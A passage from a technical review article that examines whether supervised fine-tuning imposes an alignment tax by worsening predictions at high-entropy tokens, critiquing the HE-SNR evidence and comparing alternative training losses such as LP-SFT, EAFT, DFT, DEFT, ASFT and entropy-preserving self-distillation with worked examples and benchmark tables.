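Scoring the models after every pass over the training data would show whether the harm depends on repetition. If masking uncertain tokens helps only from the second pass onwards, the model is probably memorising which continuation came next. If masking already helps during the first pass, a narrow source or too few similar examples would be more likely causes. Repeating the runs with training data from several agents could then test whether a narrow source is the cause.

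## Does worse prediction at uncertain tokens explain the alignment tax?

Wang, Fu and colleagues didn't measure an alignment tax directly. They report no test on which either LongCat model scored lower after SFT than before it. They infer the lost capability from HE-SNR, in three steps:

1. Base checkpoints with a higher HE-SNR get higher SWE-bench scores after fine-tuning.
2. SFT lowers a model's HE-SNR.
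3. Therefore SFT costs the model capability.

The first step is well supported for these two models. The figure shows the second, though the tokens may differ before and after SFT. The third doesn't follow from the other two.

### What the correlation shows

The researchers fine-tuned a series of mid-training checkpoints and averaged each resulting model's scores over three runs of SWE-bench Verified. They compared those averages with the HE-SNR of each checkpoint before fine-tuning. The Pearson correlation, which measures how close a relationship is to a straight line, was 0.965. The Kendall correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.979. If there were no ties, this means that about 99% of all pairs of checkpoints were in the same order by HE-SNR as by SWE-bench score.

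The correlation stayed high when the researchers moved the entropy threshold slightly above or below 1.24 nats. It was much weaker on the agents' thoughts (Pearson 0.558). Wang, Fu and colleagues attribute this to SFT prompt templates, which determine much of the wording there. Even so, the weaker correlation fits poorly with the idea that HE-SNR measures reasoning, since agents write out their reasoning in their thoughts.

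Each point in the correlation pairs a base checkpoint's HE-SNR with the score of the model fine-tuned from it. The correlation doesn't use the fine-tuned models' own HE-SNR. Suppose a checkpoint with an HE-SNR of 0.15 scores 40% after SFT, and one with 0.18 scores 50%. If SFT lowers the first checkpoint's HE-SNR to 0.12, the fine-tuned model still scores 40%. Extending the line through these two points to 0.12 gives 30%, which is the predicted score after SFT for a base checkpoint that starts at 0.12.

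A correlation between HE-SNR and SWE-bench scores across models needn't hold when training changes one of them. Further mid-training probably raises both HE-SNR and later SWE-bench scores, and a larger model may well do better on both. SFT differs because it teaches the model to call tools and carry a task through many turns. Wang, Fu and colleagues say that SFT elicits the skill that SWE-bench tests. Before SFT, a model would probably do very badly on the benchmark despite its higher HE-SNR, so SFT would raise its score while lowering its HE-SNR.

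A weaker version of the claim could still be true. SFT might raise the score by less than it would if it didn't worsen predictions at uncertain tokens, and that shortfall would be the tax. To test this, researchers could fine-tune one checkpoint several times, varying the number of passes or the learning rate. If the runs whose predictions worsened most on a fixed set of uncertain tokens also had the lowest SWE-bench scores, the worse predictions would be a plausible cause. Wang, Fu and colleagues describe only one fine-tuning recipe, so their data can't be used to test this.

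Where the paper presents this result, it calls it "a potential explanation" and says that the model "may sacrifice" accuracy at uncertain tokens. The introduction makes a stronger claim, that the result "uncovers an intrinsic source" of the tax. The evidence supports only the more cautious wording.

### Do uncertain tokens matter more for reasoning?

The inference would be stronger if uncertain tokens had an outsized effect on whether a model solves a problem. The best evidence that they do comes from reinforcement learning. Wang, Yu and colleagues studied a kind in which the model writes several solutions to each problem and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the tokens in correct solutions more likely and those in wrong solutions less likely. Normally every token contributes to the update, but the researchers used only the 20% with the highest entropy.

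Training Qwen3-32B on only these 20% of tokens beat training it on all tokens by 7.71 points on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam and by 11.04 points on the 2025 exam. The gains for Qwen3-14B were 5.21 and 4.79 points, and Qwen3-8B did about as well either way. Training on only the other 80% of tokens made performance much worse, and keeping 10% or 50% of the tokens worked less well than keeping 20%. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so an 11-point gain is only about three more problems solved, but both larger models improved on both exams.

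The researchers got much better results from making the model's choices more random at uncertain tokens than at other tokens, where the added randomness could turn the output into nonsense. If models benefit from spreading probability across several options at uncertain tokens, SFT could do harm by concentrating it on fewer. But *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* found that rewarding higher entropy during SFT didn't reliably help, because the reward can't distinguish a wider choice of valid steps from noise.

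*HTPO* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) built on the finding about the 20%. It sorts tokens into eight groups by the difficulty of the problem, whether the answer was right and the token's entropy, and trains on each group differently. It beat a strong standard method by 8.6% on AIME 2024 and 6.7% on AIME 2025. Since entropy is only one of the three criteria, the gains don't show how much the uncertain tokens contributed.

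These experiments support the idea that choices at uncertain tokens affect whether a solution succeeds, but they don't show that predicting a recorded token is a good measure of those choices. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching the right answer by any route, while HE-SNR gives credit only for the recorded route. The experiments also used a different set of tokens, since the most uncertain 20% of Qwen3-8B's tokens included some where the model was split evenly between two options. The entropy of such a split is well below the threshold for the High-Entropy Decision Set.

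Other work casts doubt on whether entropy identifies the important parts of reasoning. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds "no consensus on what entropy really captures in a reasoning trace". Some of these studies treat high-entropy tokens as points where the reasoning could really go different ways, while others find that removing them improves accuracy.

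The researchers tested this on six models by deleting sentences from a model's written reasoning and having the model answer from what remained. They kept the sentences with the highest average entropy, those with the lowest, or a random selection. On AIME 2025 and a set of logic puzzles, all six models did worse with the highest-entropy sentences than with random ones, though some of the gaps were tiny. When at least half of the reasoning was deleted on AIME 2025, gpt-oss-20b kept 78–90% of its original performance with random sentences and 60–89% with high-entropy ones.

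The researchers then selected individual tokens. Keeping the low-entropy ones beat random selection on mathematics but not on other subjects, because digits tend to have low entropy and carry much of the content of a calculation. When the researchers also restored the model's original internal activations at the tokens they kept, keeping only the number tokens, 10–20% of the text, recovered nearly all of the original performance. Keeping high-entropy tokens produced no comparable recovery.

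The results from the deletion experiments and from reinforcement learning are compatible, because a word like "however" can change the direction of a solution as the model writes it, yet be of little use to a model that reads the finished text. But Wang, Fu and colleagues describe the tokens in their set as critical to reasoning, and the deletion experiments show that high entropy isn't enough to make a token critical.

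### When probabilities fall but scores hold

Lowering an important token's probability doesn't necessarily change the model's output. If the token is still the most likely one, software that always picks the most likely token will still choose it.

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, measured both probabilities and scores. The study used preference training, which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one, but the objective also included an SFT term for the preferred responses. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B with eight random seeds on 549 pairs of responses about company filings. The preferred responses were mostly long pieces of analysis. Yuan then tested the model on three tasks with short, fixed answer formats. In the JSON task, the model writes a structured command for a search tool. In the router task, it assigns a query to one of five categories. In the extraction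 task, it finds a company's stock symbol, a section and a date in a passage.

| Task | Change in log probability of the correct answer, per token | Score before | Score after | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | −0.15 | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 |
| JSON | −1.04 | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 |
| Router | −1.47 | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 |

On the JSON task, the typical probability of each correct token fell to about 35% of its earlier value. For an answer of 20 tokens, that would make the whole answer about a billion times less likely, yet the score fell by only 3.5 points. For the router, log probability fell 1.4 times as far as for JSON, but the score fell more than eight times as far. Yuan suggests that the fixed structure of a JSON command limits the model's errors. Most of the JSON errors were in the company's stock symbol, the one part that the format doesn't constrain.

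Part of this mismatch may arise because Yuan measured the scores on models with weights compressed to four bits, but measured the probabilities in the table with the same training changes applied to uncompressed weights. With compressed weights, the log probability fell by only 0.22 per token on JSON and by 1.59 on the router, which matches the scores much better. But those figures start at step 20 of the 180 training steps, so they miss the beginning of the decline. The study is reasonable evidence that the size of a fall in probability doesn't reliably indicate the size of a fall in score, but the JSON result is less striking than it first looks.

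Yuan also found that strict scoring could make an alignment tax appear where there was none. Partway through training, the average extraction score was 61.6% when answers had to match the reference exactly, but 98.8% when scoring also accepted "1" for "Item 1". The model still found the right section but wrote it differently. Worse prediction at uncertain tokens could likewise reflect a change in wording rather than a loss of ability.

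The study can't show how much of the damage came from SFT, because Yuan didn't test a version without the SFT term or one with SFT alone after the starting point. Yuan also tested only one small model and adjusted 0.034% of its parameters.

Probability and performance can also move in opposite directions, as they did in GPT-3's SFT and LongCat-Flash's context extension. Establishing an alignment tax therefore requires measuring what a model can do, not just its HE-SNR.

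### Biases in the training data

Other explanations of the tax don't depend on uncertain tokens. Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024) proposed one of the earlier ones in *Disperse-Then-Merge*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on instruction data and tested it on MMLU and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. As they added data, scores rose and then fell.

In a pilot study, they tested two common explanations for the decline, that the training examples were bad and that the model was forgetting what it had learned in pretraining. The decline remained after they used an automatic evaluator to remove low-quality examples, and mixing in an equal amount of pretraining-style text hardly helped. They concluded that neither was likely to be the main cause.

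They then divided the data into ten parts, trained on nine in sequence and held back the tenth. After each part, they compared the drop in loss on the training data with the drop on the held-back data. The ratio of the first to the second rose from about 1 to nearly 20. Late in training, the loss fell most on rare words and symbols. Fu and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning biases specific to the data, and proposed that these biases damage its knowledge and reasoning.

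The ratio is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The held-back examples came from the same collection as the training examples, so learning a bias shared across the collection would lower the loss on both. A rising ratio points instead to the model memorising particular examples. The ratio can also become very large because the held-back loss has almost stopped falling. The test of forgetting isn't conclusive either, because mixing in general web text may not protect the abilities that MMLU and BBH measure.

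The decline they wanted to explain was also relative to an earlier point in SFT. After standard SFT on the full data, the model still beat the base model on all nine benchmarks, so the tax was negative by Sun and colleagues' formula. The model's MMLU score, for example, was 49.7, compared with 46.0 for the base model.

Biased data and worse prediction at uncertain tokens could both be part of the explanation. If a model memorises particular examples during repeated training on biased data, its predictions at uncertain tokens in new text could get worse, and that could lower its score. Fu and colleagues didn't sort tokens by entropy, so the pilot can't confirm this.

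### Loss of variety

Some researchers use "alignment tax" for a loss of variety in a model's answers, and here too it matters which stage of training is responsible. Liu had models answer 200 questions ten times each and grouped the answers by how much their spelling overlapped. The single-cluster rate is the share of questions for which all ten answers fell into one group. Liu measured it at each stage for two families of models:

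| Stage | Zephyr: single-cluster rate | Zephyr: average groups | Tulu 3: single-cluster rate | Tulu 3: average groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 9.28 | 0% | 9.46 |
| After SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 | 0% | 9.02 |
| After later training | 4.0% | 8.01 | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The later training was preference training for Zephyr, and preference training followed by reinforcement learning for Tulu 3. Liu concludes that preference training, not SFT, drives the collapse. If so, SFT's effect on predictions at uncertain tokens would explain little of this kind of tax.

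The single-cluster rates fit that conclusion, but they rest on few cases. Zephyr's rates correspond to three questions after SFT and eight after preference training. The average number of groups followed a different pattern. In Zephyr, SFT and preference training reduced it by about the same amount, and in Tulu 3, SFT reduced it but later training reversed most of the reduction. So SFT accounts for at least half of the general decline in variety, even though preference training caused most of the complete collapses in Zephyr.

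Losing variety can make a model less capable at tasks that call for unpredictability. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with several tuned versions, including one tuned only with SFT. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favoured 7. The base models also chose 7 most often, but their choices were much more evenly spread.

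The models then played two games against a program that could see their probabilities. In hide and seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places and the program searched the likeliest one. In rock paper scissors, the program played the move that beat the model's likeliest move. The scores are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses:

| Model | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B |
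|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 71.4 | 71.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Base model | 33.8 | 51.0 | −21.6 | −15.0 |
| After SFT | −18.2 | 6.2 | −25.4 | −21.3 |
| After SFT and preference training | −50.0 | −30.2 | −34.9 | −34.0 |
| After the full Tulu 3 recipe | −55.2 | −33.6 | −40.1 | −33.6 |

SFT alone accounts for more than half of the total drop in hide and seek, and for between a fifth and about a third in rock paper scissors. Hide and seek is the clearest case of SFT reducing a model's capability by changing its predictions at uncertain tokens. The best strategy is an even split over seven places, which has an entropy of 1.95 nats, and favoring any place over the others gives the opponent an advantage. Because the skill consists of spreading probability evenly, the loss shows directly in the model's distribution and doesn't have to be inferred from the probability of a recorded token.

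This doesn't carry over easily to coding, because an agent that needs a random number can call a Python function and usually has no opponent trying to predict its next command.

West and Potts also held four small poetry contests, in which people compared four-line poems on everyday topics. The base model won all four for originality. Tuned models won all four for pleasantness and three of the four when people were asked which poems they preferred. The tuned models had gone through more than SFT, so the contests don't isolate its effect.

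Variety may matter more to a coding agent if developers plan to use reinforcement learning after SFT. Developers usually start from the SFT checkpoint with the highest score, but Aphale and Liu warn that this can be the worst choice. In the form of reinforcement learning they studied, the model learns by comparing a group of attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing when every attempt gets the same reward. With groups of eight, more than half contain no correct attempt once the model's success rate on a problem drops below 8.3%. If SFT has put nearly all the probability on one continuation, the attempts are nearly identical and tend to succeed or fail together. The harm from narrowing would then appear only after reinforcement learning, and not in a SWE-bench score taken straight after SFT.

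### Is this a cost of alignment?

Even if SFT on coding trajectories does make a model less capable in some ways, one could object that this isn't an alignment tax in the sense that matters for safety. The LongCat models' SFT data consisted of software engineering work and was meant to turn a base model into a working coding agent, not to make it more honest or less willing to cause harm. On this view, any loss of capability comes from adapting the model to a task.

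Wang, Fu and colleagues use the term more broadly. They describe SFT as aligning the model to follow instructions as an agent, and cite Askell and colleagues, who included helpfulness in their definition of alignment. Being able to fix bugs on request makes a model more helpful.

But safety training that teaches an assistant to refuse dangerous requests often uses the same objective as training that teaches an agent to edit files. If the objective itself makes predictions at uncertain tokens worse, safety training should do so too.

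That reply depends on what caused the damage. The cause might be three passes over similar trajectories or the habits of one particular agent, and safety training need not involve either. Safety examples also differ from coding trajectories in length and content, and may affect different uncertain tokens. To find out whether the effect carries over, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a base model on coding trajectories and another on safety examples, with the same number of tokens and passes.

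The distinction also affects developers' incentives. Ouyang and colleagues worried that a high alignment tax would deter developers from adopting aligned models. That worry makes sense for safety training, which a developer could skip and still have a working product, but much less for SFT on coding trajectories, because without it the developer has no coding agent to sell.

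## Can a different training loss prevent it?

Developers who need SFT can still change its loss. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several replacements for cross-entropy, most of which treat uncertain tokens or confident conflicts differently from other tokens. Some of these losses clearly reduce forgetting, but none of the papers tests whether its loss stops a model from getting worse at predicting uncertain tokens.

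### Giving tokens different weights

The simplest change is to multiply each token's loss by a weight w:

loss = −w ln p(target)

Cross-entropy gives every token a weight of 1. EAFT, the method of Diao and colleagues, weights each token by the model's entropy over its 20 most likely tokens, divided by the highest possible value, ln 20 (about 3.0). DFT, from *On the Generalization of SFT*, uses p, the probability the model gives the target token. Dynamic Entropy Fine-Tuning (DEFT), which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, uses p^s, where s is the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. s is close to 1 when the model is confident and close to 0 when it spreads its probability widely.

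With any of these weights, the push on the target's score is w × (1 − p). The table shows this push at two positions. The first is the even choice between `grep`, `find`, `ls` and `cat`, where the target has probability 0.25. The second is a confident conflict, where the model gives 0.97 to a different token and 0.01 each to the target and two others.

| Loss | Weight | Push at the even split | Push at the confident conflict |
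|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| EAFT | top-20 entropy / ln 20 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| DFT | p | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| DEFT | p to the power s | 0.53 | 0.01 |

The ratio between the two pushes matters more than their size, because an optimiser such as AdamW rescales its updates and would largely cancel a weight that was the same for every token. Cross-entropy pushes about a third harder at the confident conflict than at the even split. EAFT pushes about six times as hard at the even split as at the confident conflict, DFT about 19 times and DEFT about 40 times. All three therefore shift training from confident conflicts towards uncertain tokens, which is the wrong direction if the harm comes from training on one of several valid continuations.

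### How LP-SFT protects the alternatives

LP-SFT keeps cross-entropy at full strength and adds a penalty. At each position in the training text, Wang, Bi and colleagues do the following:

1. Take the base model's ten likeliest tokens.
2. Remove the target, if it is one of them.
3. Rescale the base model's probabilities for the remaining tokens so that they add up to 1, and do the same with the probabilities from the model in training.
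4. Penalise the difference between the two sets of rescaled probabilities.

The loss at that position is

loss = −ln p(target) + μ Σ b ln(b / m)

where b is a rescaled probability from the base model, m is the matching one from the model in training, and μ sets the strength of the penalty (1 in the main experiments). The sum is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero only when the two are identical.

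Suppose the target is `grep`, and the base model gives it 0.4, `find` 0.3, `ls` 0.2 and `cat` 0.1, with almost nothing on any other token. Without `grep`, the remaining probabilities add up to 0.6, so the rescaled values are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Here are two ways that training could raise `grep` to 0.9:

| Model | `grep` | `find` | `ls` | `cat` | Cross-entropy | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
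| Base model | 0.40 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Alternatives shrink in proportion | 0.90 | 0.050 | 0.033 | 0.017 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Two alternatives almost vanish | 0.90 | 0.098 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 1.30 |

Both trained models predict `grep` equally well, but the penalty is nonzero only for the one that now gives almost no probability to `ls` and `cat`. The penalty's gradient with respect to each alternative's score is m − b. In the last row, a gradient descent step of size 1 on the penalty alone would lower the score of `find` by 0.48 and raise those of `ls` and `cat` by 0.32 and 0.16.

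The method removes the target and rescales the remaining probabilities so that the penalty puts no direct pressure on the target's score. Wang, Bi and colleagues calculate which target probability minimizes the loss at an even three-way split. It is 1 with both steps, as in standard SFT, 0.67 if the target stays in the set, and 0.60 if the target is removed but the rest are not rescaled.

When the model assigns high probability to a token other than the target, LP-SFT therefore pushes the target up exactly as hard as standard SFT does. The penalty preserves that token's lead over the other non-target tokens, but not over the target.

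LP-SFT also allows predictions at uncertain tokens to get worse, because it doesn't stop the probabilities of all the alternatives from shrinking together. Suppose the base model gives each of the four commands a probability of 0.25, and training leaves `grep` with 0.97 and the others with 0.01 each. The penalty is still zero, but if the four commands are equally common in new trajectories, the expected loss at that token has risen from 1.39 to 3.46.

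Varied training text makes this less likely. When the target is `grep`, the penalty keeps `find`, `ls` and `cat` in the base model's proportions, and when the target in a similar context is `find`, it does the same for `grep`, `ls` and `cat`. Both penalties can be zero only if all four commands keep those proportions. LP-SFT therefore best preserves the relative probabilities of the options where the training text shows more than one of them.

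### How well LP-SFT works

In their main test, Wang, Bi and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B for three passes on a mixture of general instructions, code and mathematics. They averaged nine scores: MMLU, plus pass@1 and pass@k on each of two mathematics tests and two coding tests. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

| Model | Average | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@16 | MMLU |
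|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66.8 | 69.5 | 89.4 | 80.5 |
| Standard SFT | 58.6 | 51.6 | 85.8 | 77.9 |
| DFT | 52.3 | 40.1 | 62.2 | 77.9 |
| EAFT | 60.5 | 51.0 | 85.6 | 78.4 |
| LP-SFT | 65.3 | 64.2 | 89.2 | 80.1 |

LP-SFT avoided about four fifths of the drop. It also had the highest average of any fine-tuning method in all eleven of the paper's comparisons, which cover four base models and several datasets. All runs used one fixed random seed, so the smaller margins could be chance. The extra compute is modest. On Qwen2.5-72B, standard SFT took 120 GPU-hours, and LP-SFT took 25 more to store the base model's predictions, which later runs can reuse.

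The exception is Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics problems, which solved 31.7% of MATH-500 on a single attempt with standard SFT but only 25.4% with LP-SFT. With sixteen attempts the scores were 70.0% and 66.2%, and LP-SFT also did worse on AIME problems. Its overall average was 0.8 points higher only because the model kept more of its coding ability and general knowledge. The base model had solved just 8.6% of MATH-500 on a single attempt, so it had a lot to learn, and its preferences among the alternatives were probably a poor guide. Wang, Bi and colleagues also suggest that stronger base models have preferences more worth keeping.

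Their explanation for the benefit fits the results less well. They argue that standard SFT can maintain pass@1 while making other routes to a solution harder to reach, which should lower pass@k. But in the mixed-data run, standard SFT lowered pass@1 by an average of 13 points across the four mathematics and coding tests, and pass@k by only 5. The model could still find most of the solutions, but less reliably. The loss of alternative routes better explains the results for DFT, which eliminated far more of them and cut pass@16 on MATH-500 by 27 points.

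The researchers prompted the fine-tuned models in a chat format and the base model in its own format, so part of the fall in pass@1 may come from the change of prompt rather than from lost ability.

Simpler versions of the penalty kept most of the improvement. On Qwen3-4B trained with general instructions, the average score was 53.3 with standard SFT and 58.8 with LP-SFT. Versions that kept the target in the set, skipped the rescaling, or did both scored between 56.8 and 57.5, keeping roughly two thirds to three quarters of the gain. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from pulling the model towards its earlier predictions, regardless of exactly how the penalty does so.

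Another version, which is more informative about uncertain tokens, used roughly as many tokens as there were plausible next tokens under the base model, instead of always using ten. Where the base model was confident, this usually left at most one alternative, and the penalty is always zero when there is only one. This version scored 57.7, keeping about four fifths of the gain, so at least in this experiment, most of the benefit came from positions with several candidates.

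### How well EAFT works

EAFT gives almost no weight to a token when the model is certain, whether its prediction is right or wrong. An even split over ten tokens gets a weight of 0.77. Diao and colleagues tested it on models that had already been through instruction tuning, measuring both the skill they were training and the average of three general tests (MMLU, IFEval and CLUEWSC):

| Model and training data | General: before | General: SFT | General: EAFT | Skill: before | Skill: SFT | Skill: EAFT |
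|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, mathematics | 81.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 68.3 | 69.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, mathematics | 84.8 | 81.6 | 83.7 | 43.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 |
| GLM4-9B, mathematics | 76.6 | 70.6 | 72.7 | 34.5 | 40.1 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, medicine | 86.1 | 81.3 | 84.5 | 72.6 | 73.6 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, tool use | 81.1 | 74.8 | 77.5 | 60.5 | 61.4 | 60.8 |

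EAFT reduced forgetting in all five cases and usually taught the new skill about as well as standard SFT. In the Qwen3-4B-Instruct mathematics case, almost all of the reduction came from CLUEWSC, the Chinese pronoun test, where EAFT scored 83.7 and standard SFT 74.5. EAFT was ahead by only 0.1 points on MMLU and 0.6 on IFEval. The three scores for standard SFT average 76.8, not the 76.5 printed in the paper. The gains for GLM4-9B and the medical model were spread more evenly over the tests.

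Tool use is the closest of these skills to the work of the LongCat coding agents. In tool-use training, EAFT avoided a little under half of the loss of general ability. But the model also improved less at using tools, by 0.3 points compared with 0.9 for standard SFT.

Diao and colleagues trained for ten passes and favoured the checkpoint with the best average over the benchmarks they report. That probably makes every method look better than it would if they had chosen the checkpoint using separate tests. They also warn that EAFT is unsuitable for correcting a model's outdated facts.

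### Why EAFT did worse in other hands

When Wang, Bi and colleagues ran EAFT themselves, it averaged lower than standard SFT in eight of eleven comparisons. Most of the gaps were under two points. The largest was 2.8 points, on Qwen3-14B trained on code, and almost all of it came from pass@1 on MATH-500, which was 22.9 for EAFT and 47.4 for standard SFT. With sixteen attempts per problem, the two models solved nearly the same share of the problems.

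Another difference is that Diao and colleagues averaged the general tests separately from tests of the skill they were training, whereas Wang, Bi and colleagues averaged all the tests together. On MMLU, the only general test both papers used, EAFT beat standard SFT in seven of the eleven comparisons, though by less than a point each time. The papers' results on general knowledge therefore conflict less than their averages do.

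Differences between the starting models could account for much of the remaining disagreement. Diao and colleagues started with models that could already answer questions in a chat, while Wang, Bi and colleagues started with base models, which still had to learn this. After a question, a base model may confidently predict another question, as GPT-3 did with its story assignments. The first word of an answer is then a confident conflict, so EAFT would give it little weight even though the model needs to learn to answer.

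The two studies also used different training data. Diao and colleagues used mathematics answers written by a much larger Qwen model and kept only the correct ones. These answers probably contained fewer errors than the other study's public datasets and were closer in style to what the smaller Qwen models already produced.

Tuning is another possible reason, since researchers often get the best results from the method they designed. Wang, Bi and colleagues used the EAFT paper's recommended settings but trained for three passes instead of ten, at twice the learning rate. They chose their own method's settings after trying alternatives on some of the same benchmarks.

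Wang, Liu and colleagues, who had no stake in either method, fine-tuned four models on mathematics. EAFT scored about level with standard SFT on mathematics tests, from 1.0 points worse to 0.3 better. To check for forgetting, they also took a Llama-3.1-8B model that had been trained on mathematics and tested it on ten sets of medical questions. They report averages of 41.9 for EAFT and 43.1 for standard SFT, but EAFT's ten scores average 44.7. These scores are weak evidence about forgetting, because the base model averaged only 22.8 on the same questions. Training on mathematics roughly doubled its score, presumably by teaching it how to answer.

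### When trusting the model's own predictions helps

DFT grew out of a comparison with reinforcement learning. *On the Generalization of SFT* shows that standard SFT is mathematically equivalent to letting the model write its own answers and giving it a reward of 1/p whenever it produces the example answer, where p is that answer's probability. The less likely the answer, the larger the reward, which can make training unstable. DFT cancels the 1/p factor by multiplying by p. This is the reverse of focal loss, an older method that gives extra weight to hard examples. The paper argues that memorising the training data is now a bigger problem than failing to learn it.

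On five mathematics tests, the average for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.9 to 18.0 with standard SFT and to 31.6 with DFT. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, looked for the limits of this advantage using a family of losses:

loss = (1 − p^α) / α

As α approaches 0, this loss becomes cross-entropy. With α = 1, it is 1 − p, which has the same gradient as DFT. The gradient with respect to the target's logit has magnitude p^α (1 − p), so a larger α reduces the influence of unlikely targets on training.

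They found that the best loss depends on how much the model already knows about the subject, which they estimated from the average probability it gave to the training tokens before SFT:

| Subject | Average target probability before SFT | Better loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | about 0.8 | 1 − p |
| Medicine | about 0.5 | Little difference |
| Reading words drawn with keyboard characters | about 0.01 | Cross-entropy |

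On the puzzles with drawn words, Qwen2.5-7B gave exactly the right answer 35.2% of the time after standard SFT and never after training with the 1 − p loss. When nearly every target has a probability of 0.01, a loss that ignores unlikely targets gives the model almost nothing to learn from. Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics results with LP-SFT may have a similar explanation, since that method also relies on the probabilities the base model already assigns.

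DEFT is designed to adjust automatically, behaving like cross-entropy when the model is uncertain and like DFT when it is confident. Wang, Liu and colleagues report that it did well across all three kinds of subject. On a mixture of general and mathematics data, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 24.0 with DEFT, 23.2 with 1 − p and 22.3 with standard SFT. Their puzzle results seem to depend heavily on the set-up, though. With standard SFT, their Qwen2.5-7B solved 0.8% of the puzzles, while Li, Qiu and colleagues reported 35.2% for the same model and kind of puzzle.

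DFT's advantage on mathematics may also depend on how the models generate their answers. *On the Generalization of SFT* sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which means choosing each token with the probability the model gives it. A model that spreads its probability widely will sometimes pick a poor token, and DFT makes this less common by concentrating probability on the most likely token. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect on any model. At 0.6, Wang, Bi and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B solved 48.3% of MATH-500 problems on a single attempt after training on mathematics with DFT, and 64.5% after training with standard SFT. The two studies also used different models and training, so temperature may not be the whole explanation. But the result suggests that some of DFT's gain comes from concentrating probability on fewer tokens, which could also make the model's predictions at uncertain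 tokens worse.

Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT) adds a restraint to DFT. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that models trained with DFT drifted steadily away from the base model, so they added a penalty on that drift:

loss = DFT loss + λ × KL(base model, model in training)

Unlike LP-SFT's penalty, this one covers the whole vocabulary, including the target. In the even four-way split, it therefore counteracts any rise in the probability of `grep` above 0.25. When the model confidently predicts a token other than the target, the penalty acts to keep that token's probability high, while the DFT term barely raises the target's.

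Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions. Its average on three medical tests was 31.4 before this training. Standard SFT raised it to 33.4 and ASFT raised it to 42.0, while DFT lowered it to 29.2. Adding ASFT's penalty to standard SFT gave 31.0, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the gain. In the runs by Wang, Bi and colleagues, ASFT beat standard SFT in six of eleven comparisons but lost all three on Llama-3.1-8B. It also took about twice as many GPU-hours on Qwen2.5-72B, because the base model has to run alongside the one in training.

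At least one developer has used ASFT at scale. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes using ASFT to train GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model, to work as an agent from a small set of selected trajectories. According to the report, ASFT made this possible without damaging the model.

### Keeping the model's predictions spread out

Two other methods counter overconfidence directly. GEM replaces the measure of distance behind cross-entropy with a different one and adds an entropy term that favours spreading probability over several tokens. In *Learning While Staying Curious*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding entropy on every token didn't reliably help, so they developed a more selective method.

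Their method, entropy-preserving self-distillation, uses a slowly updated copy of the model as a teacher. At each token, the researchers raise the teacher's temperature until its entropy H has grown by a chosen amount:

increase = 0.5 × sigmoid(2 × (H − 1.2))

The sigmoid rises from 0 to 1, so the increase is close to zero where the teacher's predictions are certain and approaches 0.5 nats where they are very uncertain. The turning point of 1.2 nats is almost the same as the threshold of 1.24 that Wang, Fu and colleagues used. The loss combines cross-entropy with a penalty on the gap between the model's log probabilities and the teacher's.

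Suppose SFT has moved the even four-way split to 0.7 for `grep` and 0.1 for each of the others, and the teacher now gives the same probabilities. The teacher's entropy is 0.94 nats, and the formula sets an increase of 0.19. A temperature of about 1.33 achieves that, giving `grep` 0.59 and the others 0.14 each. The penalty pulls the model back towards these less confident predictions. At the confident conflict, the formula sets an increase of only 0.06 nats, so the method mostly leaves the model's preferred token in place, and cross-entropy still pushes that token's probability down at full strength.

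The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 46,000 mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1:

| Model | Mathematics tests | Other tests | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.2 | 40.6 | 0.15 |
| Standard SFT | 48.5 | 51.3 | 0.31 |
| DFT | 48.4 | 53.0 | 0.29 |
| GEM | 49.3 | 53.7 | 0.66 |
| Self-distillation | 51.0 | 54.2 | 0.43 |

Self-distillation did best in both groups of tests. GEM had the highest entropy but not the highest scores, which fits the researchers' view that spreading probability helps only when it goes to sensible alternatives. This experiment had no alignment tax to reduce, since standard SFT raised the average score on the other tests by more than ten points. Standard SFT also doubled the model's average entropy instead of lowering it below the base model's level.

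GEM's results were less consistent elsewhere. Wang, Bi and colleagues found that GEM beat standard SFT in five of eleven comparisons. On Qwen3-14B trained on general instructions, GEM raised pass@k on all four mathematics and coding tests but lowered pass@1 on three of them.

### What the results imply about the cause

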